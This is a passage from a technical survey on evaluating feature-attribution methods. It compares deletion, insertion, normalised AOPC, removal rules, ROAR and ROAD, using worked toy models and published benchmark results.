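This is an ordinary least-squares fit to the drops, and it exists when the removals vary enough for the matrix to have an inverse. When the evaluator removes one feature at a time, φ* is the leave-one-out attribution. When the evaluator removes pairs from the three-feature model, φ* is (0.45, 0.15, 0.25), the only attribution that predicts every drop correctly and so has an infidelity of zero. But it gives c only 0.25, even though c contributes 0.4 to the output whatever else is present.

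Choosing which features to remove and how many at once is, in effect, choosing one attribution method as the standard for judging other methods. Edin and colleagues mention the related criticism that removal metrics are themselves attribution methods and may measure how similar another method is to them.

Overlap between a metric and the method it evaluates matters most when a published comparison includes occlusion or a similar method. If the metric correlates scores with single-feature drops and uses the same removal rule as the method, readers learn almost nothing from a win for occlusion. A win is more informative when the test removes groups of features that the method didn't remove, or replaces removed features in a different way. Anyone who wants to know about single-feature removal can skip the metric and compute leave-one-out, which needs one run of the model per feature plus one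 for the full input.

The advantage is smaller on the deletion curve. Leave-one-out always makes the best first removal, but the later steps depend on the effect of removing several features together. Suppose a model computes 0.8·max(a, b) + 0.1c + 0.1d, with all four features present. Features a and b are duplicates, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. It removes c and d first, and its deletion area is 0.75. The Shapley attribution is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), so it removes a and b first. The output falls to 0.2 after two steps, and the deletion area is 0.45, where lower is better.

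The results in *RISE* fit this pattern. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 network, occlusion had the worst deletion score of the four methods, at 0.142, compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM, 0.122 for LIME and 0.108 for RISE. One plausible reason is redundancy between parts of the image. Another is that occlusion covered squares of 64 by 64 pixels, so it ranked pixels coarsely, while the test removes them in much smaller batches.

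Sensitivity-n tests whether the scores of n features add up to the drop in the model's output when those features are removed. Edin and colleagues consider a model whose output is 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the output, so each score should be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1. No set of scores can meet both requirements, so failing the test on this model is not evidence that the attribution method is faulty.

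### Why raw scores cannot be compared between models

People also use removal tests to compare models, for example to argue that a new training technique makes a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that did this with AOPC scores. They think the conclusions may be mistaken, because the highest and lowest AOPC scores that any feature ordering can reach vary from model to model.

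Their demonstration uses four models with four yes-or-no features. All of them output 1 when every feature is present.

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The first two models are linear, so multiplying each feature by its weight gives an exact attribution. That attribution scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second depends mostly on a single feature. The other two models differ only in how they combine features. In the "or" model, the first removal never has an effect, because the other feature in the pair is enough. In the "and" model, removing x₁ immediately lowers confidence by 0.7. As a result, the best possible ordering for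 the "or" model scores lower than the worst possible ordering for the "and" model. Dividing by the original confidence would not help, since all four models start at 1.

Edin and colleagues propose a normalised AOPC, which places each score between the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

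For the three-feature model, the lowest and highest possible AOPC are 0.467 and 0.700. Normalisation changes the leave-one-out score from 0.700 to 1 and the Shapley score from 0.667 to 0.86. The normalised scores are easier to read, but a score of 1 still means only that no other order would do better on this test, so the lower score does not make the Shapley attribution less correct.

Finding the limits exactly requires trying all N! orders, and a text of 12 words has 479 million. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds an order one feature at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. It needs about BN² runs of the model. With B = 5, a text of a hundred words or word pieces took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor, and one of 512 took about ten minutes. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets. The fifth,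 the AG-News collection of news articles, needed a beam of 1,000, perhaps because some of its words matter only in combination.

The highest possible AOPC varies widely between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it was around 0.3 for a version of the language model RoBERTa trained on film reviews, and around 0.8 for a version of BERT, a similar model, trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for RoBERTa but poor for BERT.

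Edin and colleagues then checked how much normalisation changed the rankings, using twelve models and eight attribution methods. They compared the raw and normalised rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For comprehensiveness, the coefficient for rankings of attribution methods within a model was between 0.81 and 0.99, depending on the dataset. For rankings of models, it was between 0.71 and 0.93 on four datasets but only 0.25 on AG-News.

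The Normalized AOPC paper recommends normalising whenever a study compares models or interprets a score in isolation, and considers raw AOPC good enough for ranking attribution methods on one model. This is reasonable because normalisation can't change the order of the methods for a single input. However, it can change the order of their averages over many inputs, since it gives more weight to inputs where the lowest and highest possible AOPC are close together.

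Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method, DecompX, reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on film reviews but only 0.44 for RoBERTa trained on the same reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that current attribution methods rely on assumptions that fit RoBERTa poorly, such as features acting independently, but they have not tested this.

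### Which methods do well on removal tests

Methods that concentrate the attribution on a few decisive features tend to do well on deletion. Once the output has fallen close to zero, the rest of the curve adds almost nothing to the area, so the order of the remaining features hardly matters. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few removals largely determine the score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that deletion suits methods that pick out important regions sharply, including its own, which scored best on that metric. Both papers still prefer deletion to tests that add features, arguing that it examines inputs close to the original.

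Which method scores best also depends on which methods are compared. *RISE* compared methods that score whole regions or produce smooth maps, and its own method came first. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) included methods that score each pixel by passing the output back through the network. Two of these, LRP and DeepLIFT, tied for the best deletion score on 100 ImageNet images, at 0.014. Integrated gradients scored 0.029, RISE 0.044 and LIME 0.051. Pixel-level methods may do better because they find the decisive pixels sooner. Deleting pixels in the order they give may also scatter black dots over the image, which could disturb the network regardless of what the dots hide.

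A recent comparison by Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, covers ten datasets of tables, text and images, with 100 predictions from each. It includes a random control, which many comparisons leave out. The average deletion scores were:

| Method | Average deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| DFAX (Li and Ting's method) | 0.324 |
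| DLIME | 0.460 |
| SHAP | 0.525 |
| LINEX | 0.529 |
| SLISE | 0.546 |
| MAPLE | 0.567 |
| Random control | 0.571 |

DLIME, LINEX, SLISE and MAPLE, like LIME, fit a simple model around the case to be explained. Most of the established methods were only slightly better than chance. SHAP was worse than the random control on three of the ten datasets.

DFAX outperforms the other methods by a wide margin without altering the input or running the model while it explains. It uses a dataset and the model's predictions for it, and scores each feature separately. A feature gets a high score if its value is common among cases the model put in the same class and rare among the others. This helps on a deletion test because replacing a value typical of the class with a random one often removes evidence for that class.

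But this approach can miss features that the model needs. In the earlier classifier x₁ − x₂, the disturbance x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so DFAX would give it zero even though the model's accuracy depends on it. Li and Ting's results suggest that such features were not common enough in their datasets for DFAX to lose its lead, but they don't show that DFAX describes how the models compute their predictions.

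The size of the lead should also be read with some caution. Li and Ting used separate validation cases to choose each method's settings, based on its average performance on deletion and a companion test that adds features. This treats the methods equally, but the table compares versions already tuned to the metric used to rank them. The test also replaced removed features with random values from a standard normal distribution, while SHAP filled in missing features with values from the training data. That mismatch may explain some of SHAP's poor result.

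## Tests that add features

Removal tests start with the full input, where another feature may make up for the one removed. An addition test starts with an empty input and adds features back, beginning with those the attribution ranks highest. It checks whether these features are enough to produce the prediction, which a removal test does not show directly.

### Insertion and sufficiency

*RISE* proposed insertion as the companion to its deletion score. The evaluator starts with all features absent and adds them one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, running the model after each addition. The output with the top k of N features present is gₖ. The insertion score is the area under the curve of these outputs, calculated in the same way as the deletion score, except that a higher area is better.

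In the three-feature model, f = max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c, the Shapley and add-one attributions both give the order a, c, b. Adding the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 0.6, 1 and 1 and an area of 0.700. Leave-one-out gives the order c, a, b, with outputs of 0, 0.4, 1 and 1 and an area of 0.633. Insertion therefore ranks Shapley and add-one above leave-one-out, while deletion ranked leave-one-out first.

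The text version is sufficiency, which *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines as the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the highlighted words alone. A low value is good. *ERASER* covers seven text datasets and either keeps as many words as human annotators marked on average, or averages the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. In the small model, sufficiency is 0.4 when only a is kept and 0.6 when only c is kept, so a is the better choice. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident on the highlighted words than on the full text.

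A cruder test counts how many of the top features the model needs to reach its original decision. If a lender uses the small model and approves any application scoring at least 0.5, the model needs one feature with the order a, c, b and two with c, a, b. The removal count at that threshold was two for both orders.

### Insertion is removal read backwards

Keeping the top k features is the same as removing the other N − k. An insertion test therefore runs the model on the same inputs as a removal test that starts with the least important feature, but in reverse order. If the features are ranked a, c, b, insertion starts with the empty input, then adds a, then c, then b, and the outputs are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1. Removing b, then c, then a gives the same outputs in reverse. Reversing a curve doesn't change the area under it, so the area is 0.700 for both tests.

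This equivalence holds for any order and any model, as long as both tests use the same removal rule and handle ties and batches in the same way. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) notes the same equivalence for the two curves it uses to score explanations of text classifiers. The equivalence also explains why the insertion areas for the six possible orders of the small model have the same range and average as the deletion areas.

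*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines both tests with a single reference image, so the equivalence applies to its pair but not to the original pair in *RISE*. *RISE* deletes pixels by setting them to a constant but starts insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph. Blur suits insertion because the network might classify an oval piece of the photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. It would be a poor choice for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. When the *RISE* deletion and insertion scores disagree, the reason may be the direction of the test or the different ways of removing pixels.

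### Why the two tests disagree

If a model simply added up the contributions of its features, the insertion and deletion tests would always agree. Adding a feature to the empty input would change the output by as much as removing it from the full input, in the opposite direction, so a high insertion area would always come with a low deletion area. When both tests use the same removal rule, any disagreement comes from features whose effects depend on each other.

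In the small model, a and b are partly redundant. Removing a lowers the output by only 0.3 when b is present, but adding a raises it by 0.6 when b is absent. Feature c changes the output by 0.4 either way, so c should go first in a removal test and a should go first in an addition test. This reversal depends on how well b substitutes for a. If b's coefficient were w instead of 0.3, removing a would lower the output by 0.6 − w, and a should go first in both tests for any w below 0.2.

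We can write the connection as a formula. Let F be the output on the full input, let the empty input give 0, and let fₖ be the output after the top k features are gone. Then

$$\text{insertion} = F - \text{deletion} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(g_k + f_k - F\right)$$

The bracket compares what the top k features and the remaining features produce separately with what they produce together. It is positive when the two groups duplicate each other. The last term is 0.2 for the order a, c, b, which separates a from b at the first step, and 0.1 for the order c, a, b, which separates them one step later. Insertion therefore adds to a ranking's score when the ranking places one of two redundant features high and the other low.

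The bracket is negative when the groups add more to the output together than they do separately. Suppose the model is 0.6ab + 0.4c, so that a and b contribute only together. Adding a alone leaves the output unchanged, while removing it from the full input lowers the output by 0.6.

| Model | Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c | a, c, b | 0.500 | 0.700 |
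| max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c | c, a, b | 0.467 | 0.633 |
| 0.6ab + 0.4c | a, c, b | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.6ab + 0.4c | c, a, b | 0.367 | 0.433 |

The best deletion order now starts with a and the best insertion order starts with c, the reverse of the redundant model. Leave-one-out, which had the best deletion order in that model, has the worst one here. Its scores are (0.6, 0.6, 0.4), so it removes a and then b, but removing b after a doesn't change the output. Its deletion area is 0.433.

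### Reversals in published comparisons

*Making Sense of Dependence* compared twelve attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing absent pixels with black in both tests. The shared removal rule means that differences between the two rankings come only from the direction of the test. For the EfficientNet network, four of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Deletion | Rank of 12 | Insertion | Rank of 12 |
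|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.078 | 1 | 0.248 | 7 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.094 | 4 (tied) | 0.172 | 12 |
| RISE | 0.113 | 9 | 0.439 | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 0.164 | 10 | 0.367 | 2 |

In the ImageNet comparison in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, RISE and LIME had the two worst deletion scores of five methods but the two best insertion scores. Their insertion scores were 0.50 and 0.34, against 0.28 for both LRP and DeepLIFT and 0.27 for integrated gradients. The reported margins of error are below 0.01, so chance can't explain reversals of this size.

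Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared integrated gradients, LRP and the plain gradient by removing image patches, starting with either the most or the least important. When they filled the gaps with pieces of other training images, integrated gradients ranked best if the most important patches were removed first and worst if the least important were. When a generative model filled the gaps, these two results were swapped. As Blücher and colleagues also point out, a researcher who favours one of these methods could find a respectable test in which it ranks best.

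The evidence from text is milder. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradients with attention weights, the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention did better on sufficiency in five, by no more than 0.015. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, gradients scored better than the random control on comprehensiveness (0.059 to 0.034) but worse on sufficiency (0.136 to 0.122, where lower is better). LIME came first on both metrics in every dataset but one, so the choice of test would rarely have changed which method ranked first.

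Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar split for the Llama and Mistral language models. Their attribution method did well on a comprehensiveness-type score, but no method dominated on the sufficiency-type one. They used "soft" tests, which keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score instead of cutting the ranking at a fixed point. In the original version of these tests, an attribution with higher scores can look better only because the model receives more text. For example, if two attributions rank ten words identically but have average scores of 0.2 and 0.6, the test keeps an average of two words for the first and six for the second. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of an attribution's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected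 share of words.

Some reversals happen because the position of the removed pixels reveals the answer, rather than because features interact. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) examined tests that train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. An accurate attribution covers the object, so the new model can infer the answer from the position of the gap. Accuracy stays high, which counts against the attribution when the most important pixels are removed first and in its favour when the least important are removed first. Rong and colleagues report highly inconsistent rankings between the two orders for integrated gradients and two smoothed variants of it.

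The two tests sometimes agree. In *RISE*, insertion and deletion rank the four methods identically on both networks, perhaps because all four score whole regions or produce smooth maps. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) compared six methods on two datasets and found that Kernel SHAP had the best areas overall. Integrated gradients was nearly as good on both tests and much faster.

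### What kind of attribution each test rewards

Insertion rewards maps that are spread out, while deletion suits compact ones. The network may not recognise anything from a few decisive spots on a black canvas, and a smoother map also adds their surroundings. *Making Sense of Dependence* shows this effect in its own method, which hides cells of a grid laid over the image. On MobileNetV2, increasing the grid from 6 to 10 cells a side made the maps sharper. Deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Anyone comparing methods on a single test should therefore check how finely each one divides the image, since that setting alone can improve or worsen its score.

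The deletion and insertion tests both reward correct signs. For example, in the model 0.4 + 0.5a + 0.1b − 0.3c with all three features present, ranking by signed contribution gives a, b, c, with c last because it lowers the output. Ranking by absolute size gives a, c, b. The signed order scores better on deletion (0.283 versus 0.417, where lower is better) and on insertion (0.817 versus 0.683, where higher is better).

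On real networks, the signs may be too noisy to help. Blücher and colleagues averaged pixel attributions within patches and scored them on a combination of the two tests, where higher is better. Gradient times input scored 0.05 with signed values and 0.19 with absolute values. Positive and negative attributions probably cancel when averaged, while absolute values still show that the network responds to the patch. For integrated gradients, using signed or absolute values made little difference (0.23 to 0.24).

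Insertion and deletion tests differ most in how they treat duplicate features. In the earlier model with duplicates, 0.8·max(a, b) + 0.1c + 0.1d, an attribution of (0.8, 0, 0.1, 0.1) credits only one copy and gives the order a, c, d, b. Its insertion area is 0.80, the best possible, because a alone produces 0.8 and c and d supply the rest. Its deletion area is also 0.80, the worst possible, because b keeps the output at 0.8 or higher until it is removed last. The Shapley attribution ranks both copies first and scores 0.75 on insertion and 0.45 on deletion.

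Both attributions could be useful. One copy is enough for someone who wants a short list of features that suffice for the prediction, but someone who wants to stop the model from using that information needs to know about both copies.

### Combining the two scores

One compromise is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. In the three-feature model, the Shapley and add-one order scores 0.700 − 0.500 = 0.200, and the leave-one-out order scores 0.633 − 0.467 = 0.167. The combined score ranks the two orders the same way insertion does here, because they differ by 0.067 on insertion and only 0.033 on deletion.

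Blücher and colleagues arrive at the same formula, which they call the symmetric relevance gain, by comparing each test with a random order. Let R be the average area for random orders. An attribution gains R − deletion when the most important features go first and insertion − R when the least important go first. R cancels when the two gains are added:

$$\text{SRG} = (R - \text{deletion}) + (\text{insertion} - R) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}$$

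A random order scores zero on average provided both tests remove features in the same way, which gives the scale a meaningful starting point. The original *RISE* pair uses different removal rules, so a random order would not generally average zero.

The cancellation is useful because R limits how much each test can reveal. If a removal rule ruins the prediction almost immediately, R is close to 0, and even a perfect attribution can hardly improve on it in deletion. If the prediction holds until nearly all features are removed, R is close to 1, and an attribution can hardly improve on it in insertion. The experiments in the same paper fit this account. As R rose, the curves of different methods moved further apart in most-important-first order (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together in least-important-first order (−0.92).

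Blücher and colleagues tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five ways to fill removed patches, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet50. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. The combined score produced 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. Part of this stability arises because the score subtracts one area from the other, which cancels anything that raises both equally. Stable rankings make results easier to reproduce, but they don't show that the score measures the right property.

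In the final comparison, with 25 patches per image, Shapley values scored 0.47, LRP 0.35, leave-one-out 0.33, add-one 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. Leave-one-out and add-one each examine only one end of the range that the test covers, so it makes sense that Shapley values, which average over all orders, do better. Shapley values also benefited from using the same removal rule as the test, but still scored 0.40 with the least suitable alternative. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* gives a condition under which the Shapley order is optimal and an example in which it is not, so Shapley values are not guaranteed to score highest. The paper also suggests adding the results of the two tests to break ties.

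A combined score does not show which test an attribution did well on. In the model with duplicates, the attribution that credits one copy scores 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, the same as a random order on average, even though no attribution could do better on insertion. The Shapley attribution scores 0.30, so comparing the two scores would mislead a user who only needed a sufficient set of features.

Equal weighting also lets insertion affect the ranking more than deletion when insertion scores vary more. In the EfficientNet comparison, insertion scores ranged from 0.172 to 0.439 and deletion scores only from 0.078 to 0.224. RISE ranks first with a combined score of 0.326, while integrated gradients, the best method on deletion, ranks seventh with 0.170.

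Blücher and colleagues describe 1 as the best possible value of their score, but the highest score achievable on a particular model may be far lower. A score near 1 requires a tiny set of features that produces the prediction alone and whose removal destroys it. In the three-feature model, the best of the six feature orders scores only 0.200. Comparing combined scores between models therefore has the same problem that Edin and colleagues found with raw AOPC.

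## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

The removal rule, which determines what replaces a removed feature, can reverse a ranking of features by importance. For example, the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 5, so x₂ matters more. But if x₁ and x₂ average 0 and 4 in the data, replacing x₁ with its average lowers the output by 3, while replacing x₂ with its average lowers it by only 1, so x₁ matters more.

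Both results are correct because they compare the input with different things. Zero is a sensible replacement if x₂ counts how often a word occurs, since a text can easily lack the word. If x₂ is a patient's blood pressure, comparing the patient with a typical one is probably more useful, since no living patient has a blood pressure of zero.

Images rarely have such a natural replacement. Black is a colour like any other, and a photograph with black squares scattered over it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the model's output may fall for that reason alone.

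### What the rule decides in a linear model

In a linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Ranking features by this drop, largest first, gives the best score on both deletion and insertion. Integrated gradients with r as its baseline produces exactly these drops, so the choice of r also determines which attribution scores best.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for two removal rules. When the rule sets features to zero, the best order follows the products wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal. The proof omits a minus sign, but the conclusion holds.

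The other proof concerns a rule that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then optimal, and here the sign does matter. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. The lowest deletion area comes from disturbing the smallest weights first, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. The small model shows this:

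| Removal rule | Deletion area, x₁ first | Deletion area, x₂ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 4.50 | 3.50 | x₂ first |
| Set to the average (0 and 4) | 5.50 | 6.50 | x₁ first |
| Replace with noise between 0 and 1 (expected) | 5.75 | 4.25 | x₂ first |
| Add noise between 0 and 1 (expected) | 9.25 | 8.75 | x₂ first |

The gradient is (3, 1), so it ranks x₁ first and gets the worse score in the last row. The best order under added noise still depends only on the weights, while the best order when removed features are set to zero also depends on the input's values. This supports the broader claim that different replacement rules favour different attributions. If the noise averaged zero, the expected output would never change and every order would tie.

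The third row matters because the paper's list of rules for its experiments describes uniform noise as replacing the pixel's value rather than being added to it. In a linear model, replacing a feature with this noise has the same effect on average as setting it to 0.5, so the effect of removing the feature again depends on the input's values.

### Eleven rules on the same network

For deep networks the effect has to be measured. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven removal rules. Some rules used a single colour, such as black or the average of the dataset. Others filled the gap with noise, shuffled pixels, or scrambled the image's frequencies. The deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal from rule to rule. (Ranks can also change when scores barely differ, so unstable ranks don't by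 themselves reveal how much is at stake.)

The insertion ranking was much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data, as the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and that of the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, so the ranking's stability may not be a good reason to prefer insertion. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the images were still close to the original photograph.

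Their explanation is that insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, so it gives the highest score to the attribution that restores something the network can recognise in the fewest steps. That task is similar whatever the filler looks like. The stable ranking may therefore reflect how the network responds to strange images more than how it classified the photograph. On a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches, insertion was slightly unstable too, and deletion was as unreliable as before.

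Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues tested ten rules and twelve methods and found the combined score about as unstable as its two components. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues got steadier rankings by testing only rules that remove little information.

This points to a trade-off between two aims of a good rule, removing the information in a region and keeping the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how much information a rule removed by how far the network's raw class scores fell. Among the standard rules, those that removed more information also pushed images further out of distribution. The filler itself was rarely neutral, since for most of the rules the network confidently predicted some class when given an image made only of filler.

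A generative model that fills the removed region with a plausible background can put back the feature the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The generator would replace removed snow with more snow, because the rest of the picture suggests a winter scene. It would also replace a removed dog with snow, adding to the evidence the network uses. An accurate attribution would then get a poor deletion score because the generator had put the snow back.

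Picard and colleagues propose a filler image made for each network. They search for an image that brings the second-to-last layer's activations to zero, so that the output depends only on the last layer's biases. To keep the image from becoming too unnatural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average and adjust only the phases, which determine how the frequencies line up. In their plot of information removed against distance from the training data, this filler does better than the standard rules.

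The proposal is promising, but a better trade-off doesn't establish that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are more correct. Even if the whole filler image is neutral for the network, a patch of it pasted into a photograph may not be. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their search may also miss the best image. Because each network gets its own filler, a comparison between networks would change both the model and the removal rule.

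### Retraining after the removal

Another approach is to accept the altered images and change the model. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. For each attribution method, the evaluator:

1. computes an attribution for every training and test image;
2. replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour;
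3. trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images;
4. measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

A large fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. The new network was trained on images with the same kind of gaps, so the gaps are no longer outside its training distribution.

Removing pixels at random shows how much a network's unfamiliarity with altered images can affect its accuracy. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on images with 90% of their pixels missing reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, so most of the original drop came from unfamiliarity.

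Removing pixels chosen by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation reduced the retrained networks' accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. SmoothGrad did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both did far better than random removal. How the methods treat signs explains part of the poor results, because squaring the basic attributions was enough to make them slightly better than random.

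The main objection to ROAR is that it scores a different model from the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They are more cautious when accuracy doesn't fall, since the removed pixels may have been uninformative or other pixels may have carried the same information.

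ROAR can give a correct attribution a low score when features are redundant. Suppose two features are identical copies and the original model uses only one. A correct attribution ranks that copy first. After its removal, the retrained model uses the other copy and loses no accuracy, so the attribution scores no better than one that picked a useless feature. Hooker and colleagues recommend that, before retraining, evaluators mask any inputs that a sparse model is known to ignore. This would remove the second copy here, but nobody has a list of ignored inputs for a deep network.

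Their own demonstration on artificial data raises a related problem. They generated 16 features that shared a disturbance and put the signal in only four of them. They then ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking seem good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve were gone.

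Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But the twelve features are suppressor variables, so the best linear model for these data generally gives them nonzero weights and therefore depends on them. The test without retraining detected that dependence, while ROAR showed that a new model didn't need the features.

ROAR therefore fits questions about the data better than questions about one model. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. ROAR suits a search for informative genes, but not an audit of a hiring model already in use.

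The computation required is another obstacle. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Some of those datasets were for a companion test that keeps the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and that test hardly distinguished between the attribution methods.

### What the shape of the gap reveals

Retraining also lets the new model learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted. Rong and colleagues later measured how much a model could learn from these positions alone. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a network only on the masks, which record which pixels an attribution method selected. For one method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

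An identity from information theory separates what the gaps reveal from what the remaining pixels reveal. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the altered image. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and a vertical bar means "given". Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side largely determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last term subtracts the information the mask would add to the altered image. If every gap has the same flat colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the last term is zero and all of the mask's information counts toward the left side.

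To make removed pixels hard to detect, Rong and colleagues replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones. Where neighbours are also missing, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They add a little noise so that a network can't recognise the averages. A small network trained to detect replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when the replacement was a flat colour, but was much less accurate with this method.

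The new rule made different versions of the test agree far more often. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings, with 1 meaning identical orders and 0 no relationship:

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
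| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made little difference to the ranking, Rong and colleagues dropped it. They call the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. ROAD also goes back to testing the original model, which avoids the main objection to ROAR.

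Agreement between tests is reassuring only if they don't share a bias, and these tests seem to share one. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar (their correlation on CIFAR-10 is 0.89), so averaging its neighbours nearly restores a single missing pixel. Restoring the middle of a large gap is much harder. An attribution that selects a compact region will therefore remove more information than one that selects scattered pixels, even if each scattered pixel is just as important.

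*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows how strong this effect can be in ROAR with two controls that don't use the model. One removes random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, the retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as random pixels and 28% when it was removed as a rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62% and 5%. ROAR would therefore rate the random rectangle as a far better explanation than the random pixels, because it treats lower accuracy after retraining as a sign of a better explanation.

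Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before scoring them. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A different smoothing step, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood, improved the ROAR result in 74 comparisons and the ROAD result in 76. These counts record only the direction of each change, and some changes were small.

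A better score after blurring does not prove that the score is wrong. If an attribution is noisy and important pixels tend to be close together, averaging neighbouring values may give a better estimate of each pixel's importance, even though it adds no information. But Song and colleagues also construct a case in which processing the attribution removes all its information about the model and still improves the ROAR score. The label equals one of two independent features, and the original attribution shows which of the two the model treats as important. The processed attribution always ranks the feature that equals the label first, so the model retrained without that feature always does no better than chance.

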